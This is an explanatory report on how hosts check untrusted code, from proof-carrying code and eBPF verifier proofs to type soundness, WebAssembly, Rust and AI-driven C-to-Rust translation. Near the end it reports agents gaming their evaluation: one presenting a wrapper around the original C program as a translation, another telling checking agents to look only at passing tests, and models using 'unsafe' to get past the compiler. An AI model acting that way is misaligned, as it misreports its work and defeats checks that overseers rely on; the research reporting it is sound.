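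Google's main evidence is that it found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, a figure it raised to over 90 times in March 2026. But Google Play checks both the developer's identity and the app, while a website may check neither, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from identity checks. Google has required verification on Play since 2023 and still banned more than 80,000 developer accounts there in 2025. Verification may well slow repeat offenders, as Google claims, but it doesn't keep all dishonest developers out.

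The concessions also leave some objections unanswered. Few people will wait a day to try an unfamiliar app, so a developer who refuses to register will probably lose most potential users. The rule may also conflict with European Union law. The Digital Markets Act lets large platforms restrict outside apps by default to protect the integrity of the device, but other security measures can't be default settings. In *What Triggers the Gate?*, Liduma (2026) argues that a restriction counts as an integrity measure only if it responds to what the code is or does. On that reading, a default rule triggered by the developer's registration status is unlawful, however lenient its terms. Liduma says the European Commission has so far treated this as a question of degree.

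A separate, optional Google program for rival stores does include a check on the apps. From December 1, 2026, stores that register can install apps with one tap and update them in the background. In return, they must submit their whole catalog for security review, according to *Sideloading on Android* (Shivam, 2026). Shivam also cites a report that the fee is $10,000 a year.

### AI-built apps and review

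Apple says that AI development tools are driving "a surge in app submissions". It counted about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and 9.1 million in 2025, an increase of roughly 18%. Counts for 2026 are not out yet. The totals include updates, and Apple doesn't say how many of the submitted apps AI wrote, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. Apple also claims that its review has "seamlessly scaled", but its evidence is the number of submissions handled, which doesn't show how carefully anyone examined them.

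Apple and Google now use AI to help review apps. Apple's systems look for malicious patterns, compare apps and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that human reviewers can concentrate on harder cases. Google has added its latest generative models to help reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. Neither has published an error rate for these systems.

One dispute over review rules in 2026 concerned apps that build other apps. The user describes a program in words, an AI model writes it, and it runs inside the app. That conflicts with Apple's rule on downloaded code, because the new program didn't exist when Apple reviewed the app. The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple had held back updates to such apps, including Replit and Vibecode. Apple said it was enforcing an existing rule.

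AI tools also make it easier to try again after a rejection. A developer whose app fails review can have a model rewrite it, resubmit it the same day, and learn something from each rejection about what the store detects. Closing the account is a stronger response than rejecting the app, because the developer then needs another identity that will pass verification, and an AI model doesn't make a genuine one much easier to get. But closing accounts doesn't help when an honest developer submits AI-written code with a flaw that neither the developer nor the reviewer has noticed.

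## How can a host check a proof that arrives with the code?

A proof can cover all the data a program might ever receive, while an app reviewer sees only how the program behaves with the data it receives during review. In proof-carrying code, the producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the host (the consumer's system) only has to check it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced the method for code that users load into the kernel, the central part of an operating system, where a write to the wrong memory address can crash the whole machine.

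Their main example was the packet filter, a small routine that the kernel runs on every incoming network packet to decide whether to deliver it to an application. Because a filter runs so often, it should be fast and run inside the kernel. But the kernel has no reason to trust the user who wrote it.

### From machine code to a proof obligation

The host first publishes a safety policy with three parts. The precondition states what the host guarantees when it calls the code. The proof rules define which steps a proof may take. The verification-condition generator is a procedure that turns machine code into a proof obligation.

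For packet filters, Necula and Lee let the code read the packet and use 16 bytes of scratch memory. All jumps had to go forward, so every filter would stop. The precondition guaranteed that register r1 (a storage slot in the processor) held the packet's address, that r2 held its length, and that the length was at least 64 bytes, the minimum for an Ethernet packet.

Here is a simplified filter that reads four bytes at offset 8:

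```
1   r4 = r1 + 8        (address of the field)
2   r0 = load4(r4)     (read 4 bytes from there)
3   return
```

The generator works backward from the end. The return on line 3 requires nothing, so the formula there is simply "true". Line 2 is legal only if the four bytes starting at r4 are readable, so the generator adds that condition. Line 1 sets r4 to r1 + 8, so the generator replaces r4 with r1 + 8 in the condition. The precondition makes the packet's bytes readable, from r1 up to its length. The obligation is therefore, for every length len:

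> if len ≥ 64, then 8 + 4 ≤ len

The producer proves in a few steps that 8 + 4 is at most len: 8 + 4 is 12, 12 is at most 64, and 64 is at most len. The host checks that each step follows a permitted rule, then runs the filter on any number of packets without checking its reads again.

If the producer changes the offset to 62, the obligation becomes "if len ≥ 64, then 62 + 4 ≤ len". This is false for a 64-byte packet, because the code reads bytes 62 to 65 and the packet ends at byte 63. If the proof rules are sound, the false obligation has no proof, so the host rejects the filter. The producer can fix the filter by adding a test that returns early if the length is below 66. The generator adds the test's outcome to the obligation for the code that follows, which gives "if len ≥ 64 and len ≥ 66, then 66 ≤ len". This is easy to prove.

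The real policy allowed only eight-byte reads at addresses divisible by eight, and it had to account for 64-bit registers, whose values wrap around to zero when a sum gets too large. Even the rule that (a + b) − b equals a needed the premise that a was a valid register value.

A policy can also cover more than memory bounds. In another of Necula and Lee's examples, user code receives the address of a kernel table entry that holds a tag and a data word. The code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The obligation then includes "if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable", and code that skips the tag test has no proof.

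Loops are harder because working backward from the end never finishes if the code can jump back. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula has the producer send an invariant for each loop. The host requires a proof that the invariant holds when the loop starts and after every pass, so a dishonest producer gains nothing by sending a false one.

### What tampering can achieve

If an attacker intercepts the filter and changes the offset from 8 to 62, the host needs a proof that 66 ≤ len, because it derives the obligation from the code it received. The enclosed proof proves only 12 ≤ len, so the host rejects the package. If the attacker edits the proof instead, either a step no longer follows or the proof establishes the wrong statement.

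A cleverer attacker could change the offset to 20 and enclose a new proof that 24 ≤ len. The host would rightly accept the altered filter, which still reads only inside the packet. This is why Necula and Lee could call their packages tamper-proof without using any cryptography.

Tampered code that passes the proof check still obeys the policy, but it may do the wrong thing. A packet filter altered to read the wrong field would select the wrong packets, and it might hide an intruder's traffic from a monitoring program. Checking a signature would expose that change, so signatures and proofs complement each other.

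It makes no difference whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, because the host checks it. The host still has to trust the policy, the generator and the proof checker. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C.

### The 1996 measurements

Necula and Lee wrote four filters in hand-tuned assembly language, a readable form of machine code, for a 175-MHz DEC Alpha computer.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
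|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Producing one took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that the authors called a toy.

Once loaded, the proof-carrying filters ran faster than every alternative tested. The usual method at the time, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), interpreted each filter and checked every memory access as it happened, and was about ten times slower. The proof-carrying filters were also faster than filters written in the safe language Modula-3, and about 25% faster than those made with software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200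 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network used for the tests carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. The Modula-3 filters were compiled, so they were slower partly because nobody had tuned them by hand. The comparison with fault isolation is fairer because it used the same assembly code with checks added. The tenfold lead was over an interpreter, and Linux can now translate packet filters into machine code, which removes much of that advantage.

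### Compilers that produce the proof

None of the four filters contained a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that did, but they had to write the loop's invariant by hand. The routine was twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But few programmers would write invariants for every loop of a large program.

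A compiler for a safe language already works out many of the facts a proof needs. If it leaves out a bounds check on an array, for example, it has worked out that the index can't be too large. A certifying compiler records these facts and delivers a proof along with the machine code. Necula and Lee had a toy version in 1996 and followed it in 1998 with Touchstone, for a safe subset of C. In 2000, they and several colleagues described Special J, for Java. The host doesn't have to trust a certifying compiler, because if a bug in it produces unsafe code, the proof will fail the host's check.

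The host does have to trust the generator, which grows with the language and the processor. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel of Princeton University objected that the generator in one commercial system had about 23,000 lines of C. The host also had to trust the typing rules of the source language, because it accepted them as axioms.

Appel's version uses neither the generator nor those axioms. The policy defines, in a general-purpose logic, what each machine instruction does and what it means for a program to be safe. The producer has to prove everything else from these definitions, including the typing rules. Appel and his colleagues later reduced the whole trusted base to under 2,700 lines. Much of the work moved to the producer, and the Princeton group took years to prove the typing rules from first principles.

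### Why proof-carrying code did not spread

Proof size looked like an obstacle at first. Necula and Lee warned that proofs could grow exponentially with program length, especially in code with long runs of conditional jumps. In 2001, Necula and Shree Rahul replaced the full proof with a string of bits specifying which rule the checker should try whenever it had a choice. For compiled Java programs, these strings averaged 12% of the size of the code, so proof size can't be the whole explanation.

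The policies were probably a bigger problem. Certifying compilers mostly proved that machine code respected the types of its source language, but Java already gave consumers type safety by shipping programs in a form the host can type-check. (Java later added stack maps, proof-like notes that save the host part of the analysis.) Consumers might have cared more about a policy such as "this app doesn't send my contacts to anyone without asking". But such a policy is hard to state as a rule about machine instructions, and a compiler can't prove a property that the source language doesn't enforce.

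People would then have to find the invariants by hand, and the producer would pay for that work even though the consumer got the assurance. Producers had little reason to supply proofs as long as consumers accepted signed packages without them.

### Certificates for a solver's answer

The same idea did catch on for programs that solve logical problems. A SAT solver takes a formula built from variables that are true or false and looks for values that satisfy it. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If it returns "unsatisfiable", there are no values to check, so a wrong result looks the same as a right one. This matters because verification tools usually use a solver to search for an input that breaks the rule, and they accept the program if the result is "unsatisfiable".

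A solver can supply a proof certificate with such an answer. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates LRAT, a widely used certificate format, with a formula of four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No values of x and y satisfy all four clauses, and the certificate shows this in two steps. Each step adds a clause that follows from earlier ones, with a hint that lists the clauses to look at, in order.

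Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false because neither of its alternatives holds. The assumption was wrong, so x must be true.

Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. An empty clause offers no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it, and deriving it means that the formula contradicts itself. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 is false. The refutation is complete. In an LRAT file, with x numbered 1 and zeros marking the end of each list, it takes two lines:

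```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Without hints, the checker would have to search for the clauses that force a value. Searching millions of clauses quickly takes elaborate data structures, much like those inside the solver. An older format, DRAT, requires this search. An LRAT checker instead looks up each clause in the hint, confirms that all but one of its alternatives are false, and sets the remaining one to true. At the last clause in the hint, it confirms that every alternative is false. Full LRAT has a few more kinds of steps, but the checker is still small enough that several research groups have proved theirs correct.

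A proof can be large even when each of its steps is small. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about coloring the whole numbers, and the proof took up almost 200 terabytes.

SMT solvers need further kinds of certificate for arithmetic. Suppose a solver claims that x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 can't all be true. It can supply a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three. The checker rewrites the last two as −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −1, adds all three, and gets the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates that include such multipliers. His checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that a verification tool needed from Z3 for 20 Rust packages. The packages were his own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code.

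### How Linux checks a program that carries no proof

BPF, the slow interpreter in the 1996 comparison, has grown into eBPF, which lets users load programs into the Linux kernel for networking, security and performance monitoring. *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of Meta's servers runs more than 50 of these programs. They usually arrive without proofs, so a kernel component called the verifier has to establish on its own that they are safe.

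The verifier simulates the program along its possible paths. The actual values aren't available before the program runs, so for each register the verifier tracks the lowest and highest possible values and which bits are certain. Tests in the program narrow these ranges. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the example of a program comparing a value with 8. On the path where the value is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9, and on the other path a maximum of 8. An eBPF version of the filter above would first test that the packet has at least 12 bytes. Because of that test, the verifier would allow the read at offset 8.

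The number of paths can double with every branch. To limit the work, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a point it has already checked with the same or wider ranges of values. It may still go through a loop pass by pass, so a loop of 20 instructions that runs up to 100 times can count as a few thousand instructions, according to eBPF Docs. The verifier gives up after processing a million instructions (Alden, 2025, *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*).

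The verifier aims to be sound, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program stores a list of function calls at the start of the buffer, and the kernel reports the list's size, u, which is between 0 and 800 bytes. The program then stores a second list directly after the first and allows it the remaining 800 − u bytes. This can't overflow, because u + (800 − u) is always 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each quantity. Since the second list's starting point and length each range from 0 to 800, the verifier concludes that the list could end as far along as byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

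Lyu and colleagues found a different kind of case, in which a program checked that an index was below 11, called another function, and then used the index to write to an array with 11 elements. The program stored the index at a memory address where the verifier doesn't track ranges, so the verifier no longer had the result of the check when it reached the write, and it rejected the program. A developer spent hours debugging the rejection.

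The error messages make such cases harder to fix. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections. They point out that a message shows where the verifier stopped, which may be much later in the program than where it lost the information it needed.

### Sending the kernel a proof on request

Making the verifier more precise would add complicated code to the kernel, where a bug is most dangerous. In *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich proposed that the kernel should request a proof when its own analysis fails. Sun submitted the code for their system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), to the kernel's developers in November 2025 as *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*.

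When the verifier is about to reject a program, BCF goes back over the instructions that led to the problem and records exactly how the program computed each value, without reducing it to a range. It then builds a formula stating that the program reaches this point and breaks the rule. For the 800-byte buffer, the formula is essentially:

> 0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800

The kernel passes the formula to user space, where ordinary programs run, and an SMT solver called cvc5 tries to refute it. The kernel checks the returned proof and then continues its analysis with the new fact. Cai and colleagues show that the proof for this formula has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The main argument is that u + (800 − u) equals 800, so the second condition becomes 800 > 800, which is false. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

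Proofs can be much longer than the reason a person would give. In one of Hao Sun's examples, a value can only be 0 or −134, but the verifier follows a branch that requires it to be −136 and finds an error there. The proof that the program can never take that branch has 715 steps.

With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. These are the developers' own results, and the 79% applies to their collection, not to rejected programs in general. The maintainer Alexei Starovoitov had noticed that many of the failures were alike. Replying to a question from him, Hao Sun (2025) explained that the collection began as 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source code in different ways, and that the team kept those that led the verifier through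 a different analysis.

Linux users don't have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, but they do have to trust the proof checker, which has about 5,000. Cai and colleagues have since found 13 bugs in the checker and built a formally verified replacement. Users also still have to trust the existing verifier, because BCF relies on it to build the right formula. So although BCF lets Linux accept more safe programs, it doesn't reduce the amount of code that users have to trust.

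The patches went out as a request for comments, and Starovoitov wrote that his question was "not a review yet". The kernel's developers do not appear to have merged them. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, is closer to the 1996 scheme. Its compiler runs a copy of the verifier, predicts where the kernel will need proofs, and puts them in the program file.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes a larger change. The producer would supply the invariant for each loop, and a small checker in the kernel would only confirm it, without any searching. The kernel would no longer have to go through the loop repeatedly. Fink and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have a prototype that handles some eBPF programs, and they describe its results as preliminary.

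They also name an obstacle that Necula and Lee didn't face with their short policy for packet filters. The producer and the kernel need a shared safety policy that covers every instruction and every kernel function an eBPF program can call, and it has to change whenever the kernel does. Linux has no such policy in writing. Lyu and colleagues describe the current rules as "more like folklore knowledge", scattered over mailing lists, comments and tests. In practice, a program counts as safe if the current verifier accepts it, and a producer can't write a proof against that standard.

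## What do type checkers and memory-safe languages rule out?

Unlike eBPF, many programming languages have a written safety policy, in the form of type rules. A type describes the kind of value an expression gives, such as a whole number, text or a reference (the location of an object in memory). The type checker works out a type for every part of a program and rejects the program if the parts don't fit together, for instance if the program divides text by 2. Passing this check proves a limited property of the program. The checker can usually find the proof automatically, because the property is simple and the programmer's declarations supply most of the reasoning.

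Type checkers are incomplete, like other sound checkers. The expression `1 + (if 1 < 2 then 5 else "five")` would always give 6, but a typical checker rejects it because one branch is text.

### Progress and preservation

A type system is sound if a program that passes the check never gets stuck, meaning that it never reaches a point where the language has no rule for what happens next. Adding 5 to "true" would be such a point. The usual proof, in a style that Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen introduced in 1994, combines two statements. Progress means that a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step. Preservation means that every step leaves the program well typed. In symbols, ⊢ e : T means that the expression e has type T, and e → e′ means that e becomes e′ in one step:

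> Progress: if ⊢ e : T, then e is a finished value, or e → e′ for some e′.
>
> Preservation: if ⊢ e : T and e → e′, then ⊢ e′ : T.

The expression (2 + 3) < 4 has the type "true or false". Progress guarantees that it can take a step, which gives 5 < 4. Preservation guarantees that 5 < 4 has the same type, so progress applies again, and the next step gives the finished value "false". The same argument works for any number of steps, so it also covers programs that never stop.

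The guarantee that soundness provides depends on which steps the language defines. When a program writes to `buffer[i]`, Java and Rust compare i with the buffer's length as the program runs and raise an error if i is too large. They don't prove beforehand that i is below 64. Raising the error is a defined step, so the program isn't stuck. The ten-line function would still lack its length check in either language, but a 65-character message would cause an error instead of overwriting other memory. C's types don't give this protection, because the C standard doesn't define what happens after a write outside an array, and C lets programmers turn any number into an address.

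### Java bytecode and stack maps

Java compilers translate source code into bytecode, instructions for a simple imaginary machine that keeps intermediate results on a stack. The consumer receives the bytecode without the source, and an attacker can write bytecode by hand, without a compiler. This mattered in the 1990s, when browsers began to run bytecode from any web page that offered it. Java therefore checks the types again on the consumer's machine, a step called bytecode verification.

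The following method takes an integer n and a reference to a piece of text s, and is supposed to return a reference to text:

```

stack afterwards
1  iload_0     push n                         integer
2  ifeq 5      remove n; if it is 0, go to 5  empty
3  bipush 42   push the integer 42            integer
4  goto 6                                     integer
5  aload_1     push the reference s           reference
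6  areturn     return the reference on top
```

Line 6 is a merge point, which the program can reach from line 4 with an integer on the stack or from line 5 with a reference. No type covers both, so the verifier rejects the method. It tracks types, not values, so it would reject the method even if every caller passed 0 for n. If it accepted the method, the caller could treat 42 as the location of an object. An attacker could then replace 42 with another number to choose which memory to read. Two references to different kinds of object would be less of a problem, since the verifier could merge them into a more general type, such as "some object".

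The original verifier had to work out the types at merge points by repeated analysis. It went through the instructions, merged the types that arrived at each point from different directions, and reanalyzed the instructions that followed whenever a merge changed a type. In a loop, for example, a variable might start as text and hold another kind of object by the end of a pass. The verifier then had to widen the variable's type to "some object" and analyze the loop again. Types can widen only a limited number of times, so the analysis always ended, but Andreas Gal and colleagues showed in 2003 that a small, specially built file could make it run for a long time.

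Eva Rose and Kristoffer Høgsbro Rose had proposed a remedy in 1998. Java adopted it for ordinary computers in 2006 and later made it compulsory for new class files, which hold bytecode. The compiler adds stack maps, which list the expected types at each merge point. The verifier goes through the code once. At every jump it checks that the current types fit the map at the destination, and it continues from each merge point with the types in the map.

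A false stack map doesn't help an attacker. If the map for line 6 lists a reference, the jump from line 4 fails the check, and if it lists an integer, line 5 fails. The map is a simple proof certificate with the same role as the loop invariants in proof-carrying code. Computers check such certificates every day when they load Java programs.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, a bytecode that the main browsers adopted in 2017, needs no separate maps. A Java jump can go to any instruction in the same method, but WebAssembly has structured control flow: code consists of nested blocks, loops and conditionals, and a branch can only leave a block that surrounds it or restart a loop that surrounds it. Each of these structures declares the types of its results, so the information from a stack map is already part of the code. Here is a version of the faulty merge:

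```
local.get 0          push the integer n
if (result i32)      both branches must leave a 32-bit integer
  i32.const 42       push the integer 42
else
  f64.const 1.5      push a floating-point number
end
```

The validator reads this from top to bottom, tracking the types on the stack and the structures still open. At `else` it finds an integer, as required. At `end` it finds a floating-point number instead and rejects the code. It never goes back, so validation time grows in proportion to the length of the code, and a browser can validate a program while it is still downloading.

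Conrad Watt of the University of Cambridge wrote out the WebAssembly rules in the proof assistant Isabelle and published a machine-checked proof of their soundness in 2018. The work exposed several errors in the draft specification, which WebAssembly's designers then corrected. Watt also proved a validator correct. The soundness proof covers the specification, but browsers run their own, faster implementations, which users still have to trust.

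Validation leaves much of the isolation to the runtime, the software that executes the code. A WebAssembly program typically keeps its data in one array of bytes, and an address is an integer. Validation doesn't limit that integer, so the runtime has to block any access beyond the end of the array. The host also decides which outside functions the program can call. If it provides none, the program can calculate but can't open a file or contact a server. Validation also accepts endless loops, so the host needs a time limit to stop them.

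These measures protect the host from the program, but they don't stop the program from corrupting its own data. The ten-line function, compiled from C to WebAssembly, still writes past the end of its buffer and damages other data in the program's array. Daniel Lehmann, Johannes Kinder and Michael Pradel showed in 2020 that some attacks of this kind are easier in WebAssembly than in ordinary machine code. For example, the array has no read-only areas, so an overflow can change values that the programmer meant to be constant.

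### Rust's borrowing rules

Rust prevents most such faults inside the program as well. It is an alternative to C and C++ for work where speed matters, so it has no garbage collector, the part of Java's runtime that finds and frees unused memory. Instead, the Rust compiler works out from the source code when each value's memory can be freed.

Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any time there can be many references that only read the value or a single one that can change it, but not both. No reference may outlive the value. The compiler accepts this program:

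```rust
fn main() {
    let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
    let first = &names[0];
    println!("{first}");
    names.push(String::from("Alan"));
}
```

It rejects the same program with the last two lines swapped:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
    let first = &names[0];
    names.push(String::from("Alan"));
    println!("{first}");
}
```

Here `first` is a read-only reference into the list, and the program still needs it after `push` changes the list. If the list has no room for another name, `push` moves it to a larger area of memory and frees the old one. `first` would then refer to freed memory, which might already hold something else. The C++ equivalent compiles, and attackers often exploit this kind of fault, called use-after-free. The swapped program would be harmless if the list had room, but the Rust compiler rejects it anyway.

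### Unsafe blocks and RustBelt

Some correct code can't satisfy these rules. For example, `split_at_mut`, a function in Rust's standard library, splits a list at position k and returns two references so that the caller can change both halves. The halves don't overlap, but the compiler can't establish that, so the function relies on an `unsafe` block.

Inside an unsafe block, the programmer can use a few operations that the compiler can't check. The main ones are following a raw pointer, which is an address that may not be valid, and calling functions marked as unsafe, including most functions written in C. The usual checks on types and references still apply. The programmer must ensure the rest, in this case that k is not past the end of the list. If the library had left out this check, a caller could write outside the list even with no unsafe code of their own.

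Progress and preservation can't be proved in the usual way for a library like this, because the unsafe block doesn't follow the type rules. RustBelt, which Ralf Jung and colleagues published in 2018, instead defines in logic what each type guarantees about memory. A reference that allows a value to be changed, for example, guarantees exclusive access for a certain period. RustBelt proves in Rocq that safe code upholds these guarantees. For a library with unsafe blocks, someone has to prove separately that its functions uphold the guarantees of their declared types. A program written in safe code that uses only libraries proved this way is free of memory errors and of data races, in which one thread changes memory while another uses it without coordination.

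The team proved this for core versions of several standard libraries and found a bug in Rust's lock library that let safe code cause a data race. But most libraries with unsafe blocks have no such proof. RustBelt also covers a simplified version of Rust, and it doesn't cover the compiler, where researchers found type-safety bugs in 2026.

### Memory errors in Android

Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). The number of memory-error vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory errors' share for that year was below 20% for the first time.

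Most of Android's code was still in C and C++ in 2024. Memory errors could still fall so quickly because they are concentrated in new code, and programmers gradually find and fix the older ones. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average and the decline is exponential, the fraction left after five years is e<sup>−5/2.5</sup>, or about 0.135. Five-year-old code would then have about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google's estimate ranges from 3.4 to 7.4 times.

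Old code still causes serious trouble, though. Google's November 2026 update fixed a buffer overflow that could let an attacker take over a phone without the user doing anything. The flaw was in C++ code for making video and photo previews, in a component from 2017, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). About 44% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

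Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

Chance alone can't explain the gap, even though the Rust rate is based on a single flaw. If flaws occur independently, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1 per million lines (at the usual 95% confidence level), which is some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Rust code is also newer, so more of its flaws may remain undiscovered. If flaws have an average lifetime of 2.5 years, people would have found about a third of those in year-old code. Correcting for that would triple the estimate, which is far too little to explain a thousandfold difference.

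The comparison was not randomized. Google's engineers chose which components to write in Rust, and the C and C++ figure comes from years when tools and habits were different. These limitations matter more for the smaller differences Google reports. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, but the Rust changes may have been easier, or their developers more careful. A thousandfold difference in memory errors is much harder to explain this way, particularly because the compiler rules out most of those errors by design.

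About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would have about 200 vulnerabilities. They seem to have far fewer, perhaps because the unsafe code is confined to small blocks that reviewers examine closely.

### What well-typed code can still do

None of these checks stops a program from misusing the functions it is allowed to call. A program that reads a password file and sends it to a stranger's server is well typed as long as it passes text to functions that expect text. The Shai-Hulud worm, which stole passwords and tokens through npm, was written in JavaScript, a memory-safe language.

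Rust packages can be malicious too. In September 2025 the security company Socket reported two that worked as logging tools but also searched for cryptocurrency keys and sent them to the attacker. A Rust package can also include a script that runs with the developer's permissions while the developer compiles it. Rust's type checker doesn't distinguish packages that contact servers from those that only format text. A WebAssembly host can prevent code from contacting servers by not providing it with network functions.

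Honest programmers also write dangerous logic in safe languages. In 2021 researchers found that Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch code from a server and run it. An attacker only had to get that text into a log, for instance by typing it as a user name. The repaired ten-line function, which drops the word "cancelled" from a payment instruction, would also pass a type checker.

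*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tested which flaws disappear when a real program moves to Rust. The researchers put 20 past vulnerabilities back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter written in C. AI agents then translated it into Rust without unsafe blocks, and the researchers tried the original attacks on the result. They judged that 14 vulnerabilities were gone. In four more, the memory corruption was gone, but the program could still fail in another way, for example by crashing. The last two remained, and both let an attacker crash the interpreter by making it call itself until it ran out of stack space. Rust's rules don't explain all of the improvement, because two of the 14 were logic errors that Rust would have allowed.

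### AI translation from C to Rust

Much C code is still in use, and translating it into Rust by hand is expensive. C2Rust, an automatic translator that follows fixed rules, preserves the program's behavior but turns every pointer into a raw pointer, so *ENCRUST* (2026) calls its output "wholly unsafe". *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models can restructure a program to suit Rust's rules but may also use `unsafe` to get past the compiler. Its training method, which combined translation rules with test results, reduced the unsafe rate by about 13% on functions from the Linux kernel and Huawei.

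How much unsafe code remains depends on the program and on what the model is given. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 300 small C programs from the code, a written description of what it does, or both. In *Req2Rust*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated seven C++ projects, once with an ordinary coding agent and once with a system that first lists the behavior to preserve. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues also translated six C interpreters, including mujs without the added vulnerabilities.

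| Translation | Unsafe code left | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tadesse and colleagues, from code | 82 blocks | 98.6% |
| From a description | 14 blocks | 95.3% |
| From both | 22 blocks | 98.3% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, ordinary agent | 0.31% | 69.5% |
| With a list of required behavior | 1.78% | 91.9% |
| Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, six interpreters | none | 100% of supplied tests, 62–92% of unseen tests |

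A model that works from a description has no C pointers to imitate, which probably explains why it wrote less unsafe code. But descriptions can leave out important details, so Tadesse and colleagues had the model write a new C program from each description, ran tests on it and used the failures to correct the description. Without this step, only 86% of the Rust programs passed. They later used the same tests to grade the Rust code, so the 95.3% figure may be somewhat inflated.

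In the C++ projects, the translation with less unsafe code was often the worse one. For a messaging library that depends on a C library, the ordinary agent wrote a translation with no unsafe code, but it passed only 3.3% of the tests. The other system's version had an unsafe rate of 6.83% and passed every test. In a separate trial on the window manager of the OpenHarmony operating system, the ordinary agent avoided unsafe code by replacing many calls to the rest of the system with variables inside the Rust program, which left out the connection that the window manager needs. Not all unsafe code is necessary, however. With the step that removes avoidable unsafe code turned off, the average unsafe rate for the seven C++ projects rose from 1.78% to 5.0%, and the translations passed just as many tests.

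Counting unsafe blocks can mislead in other ways. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes a tool that removed the `unsafe` label from a function but kept the risky operation inside it, so callers no longer had a warning. Conversely, a good translation can raise the count by replacing one large unsafe function with several small unsafe blocks. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) leaves the raw count out of its main measures for this reason. In that project, a developer with AI agents translated a client and a server in 37 working hours. Late in the work, the client's unsafe blocks fell from about 86 to 40.

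The six interpreters contain no unsafe blocks, but the tests they failed show that a memory-safe translation can still be incorrect. Each translation cost between $460 and $1,780 and took 28 to 90 hours, with a few minutes of human help at a time. In a comparison run without the usual division into small stages, an agent wrote a program that called the original C program and presented it as a translation. In a second attempt, the agent in charge told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. The Rust compiler couldn't detect either problem because neither broke a type rule.

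The largest example so far is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025. Its developers moved it to Rust from Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (May 2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in the version then in preparation and judged that most could be removed. Anyone can repeat the text search that produced the count, but the judgment is weaker evidence because an AI system wrote the audit.

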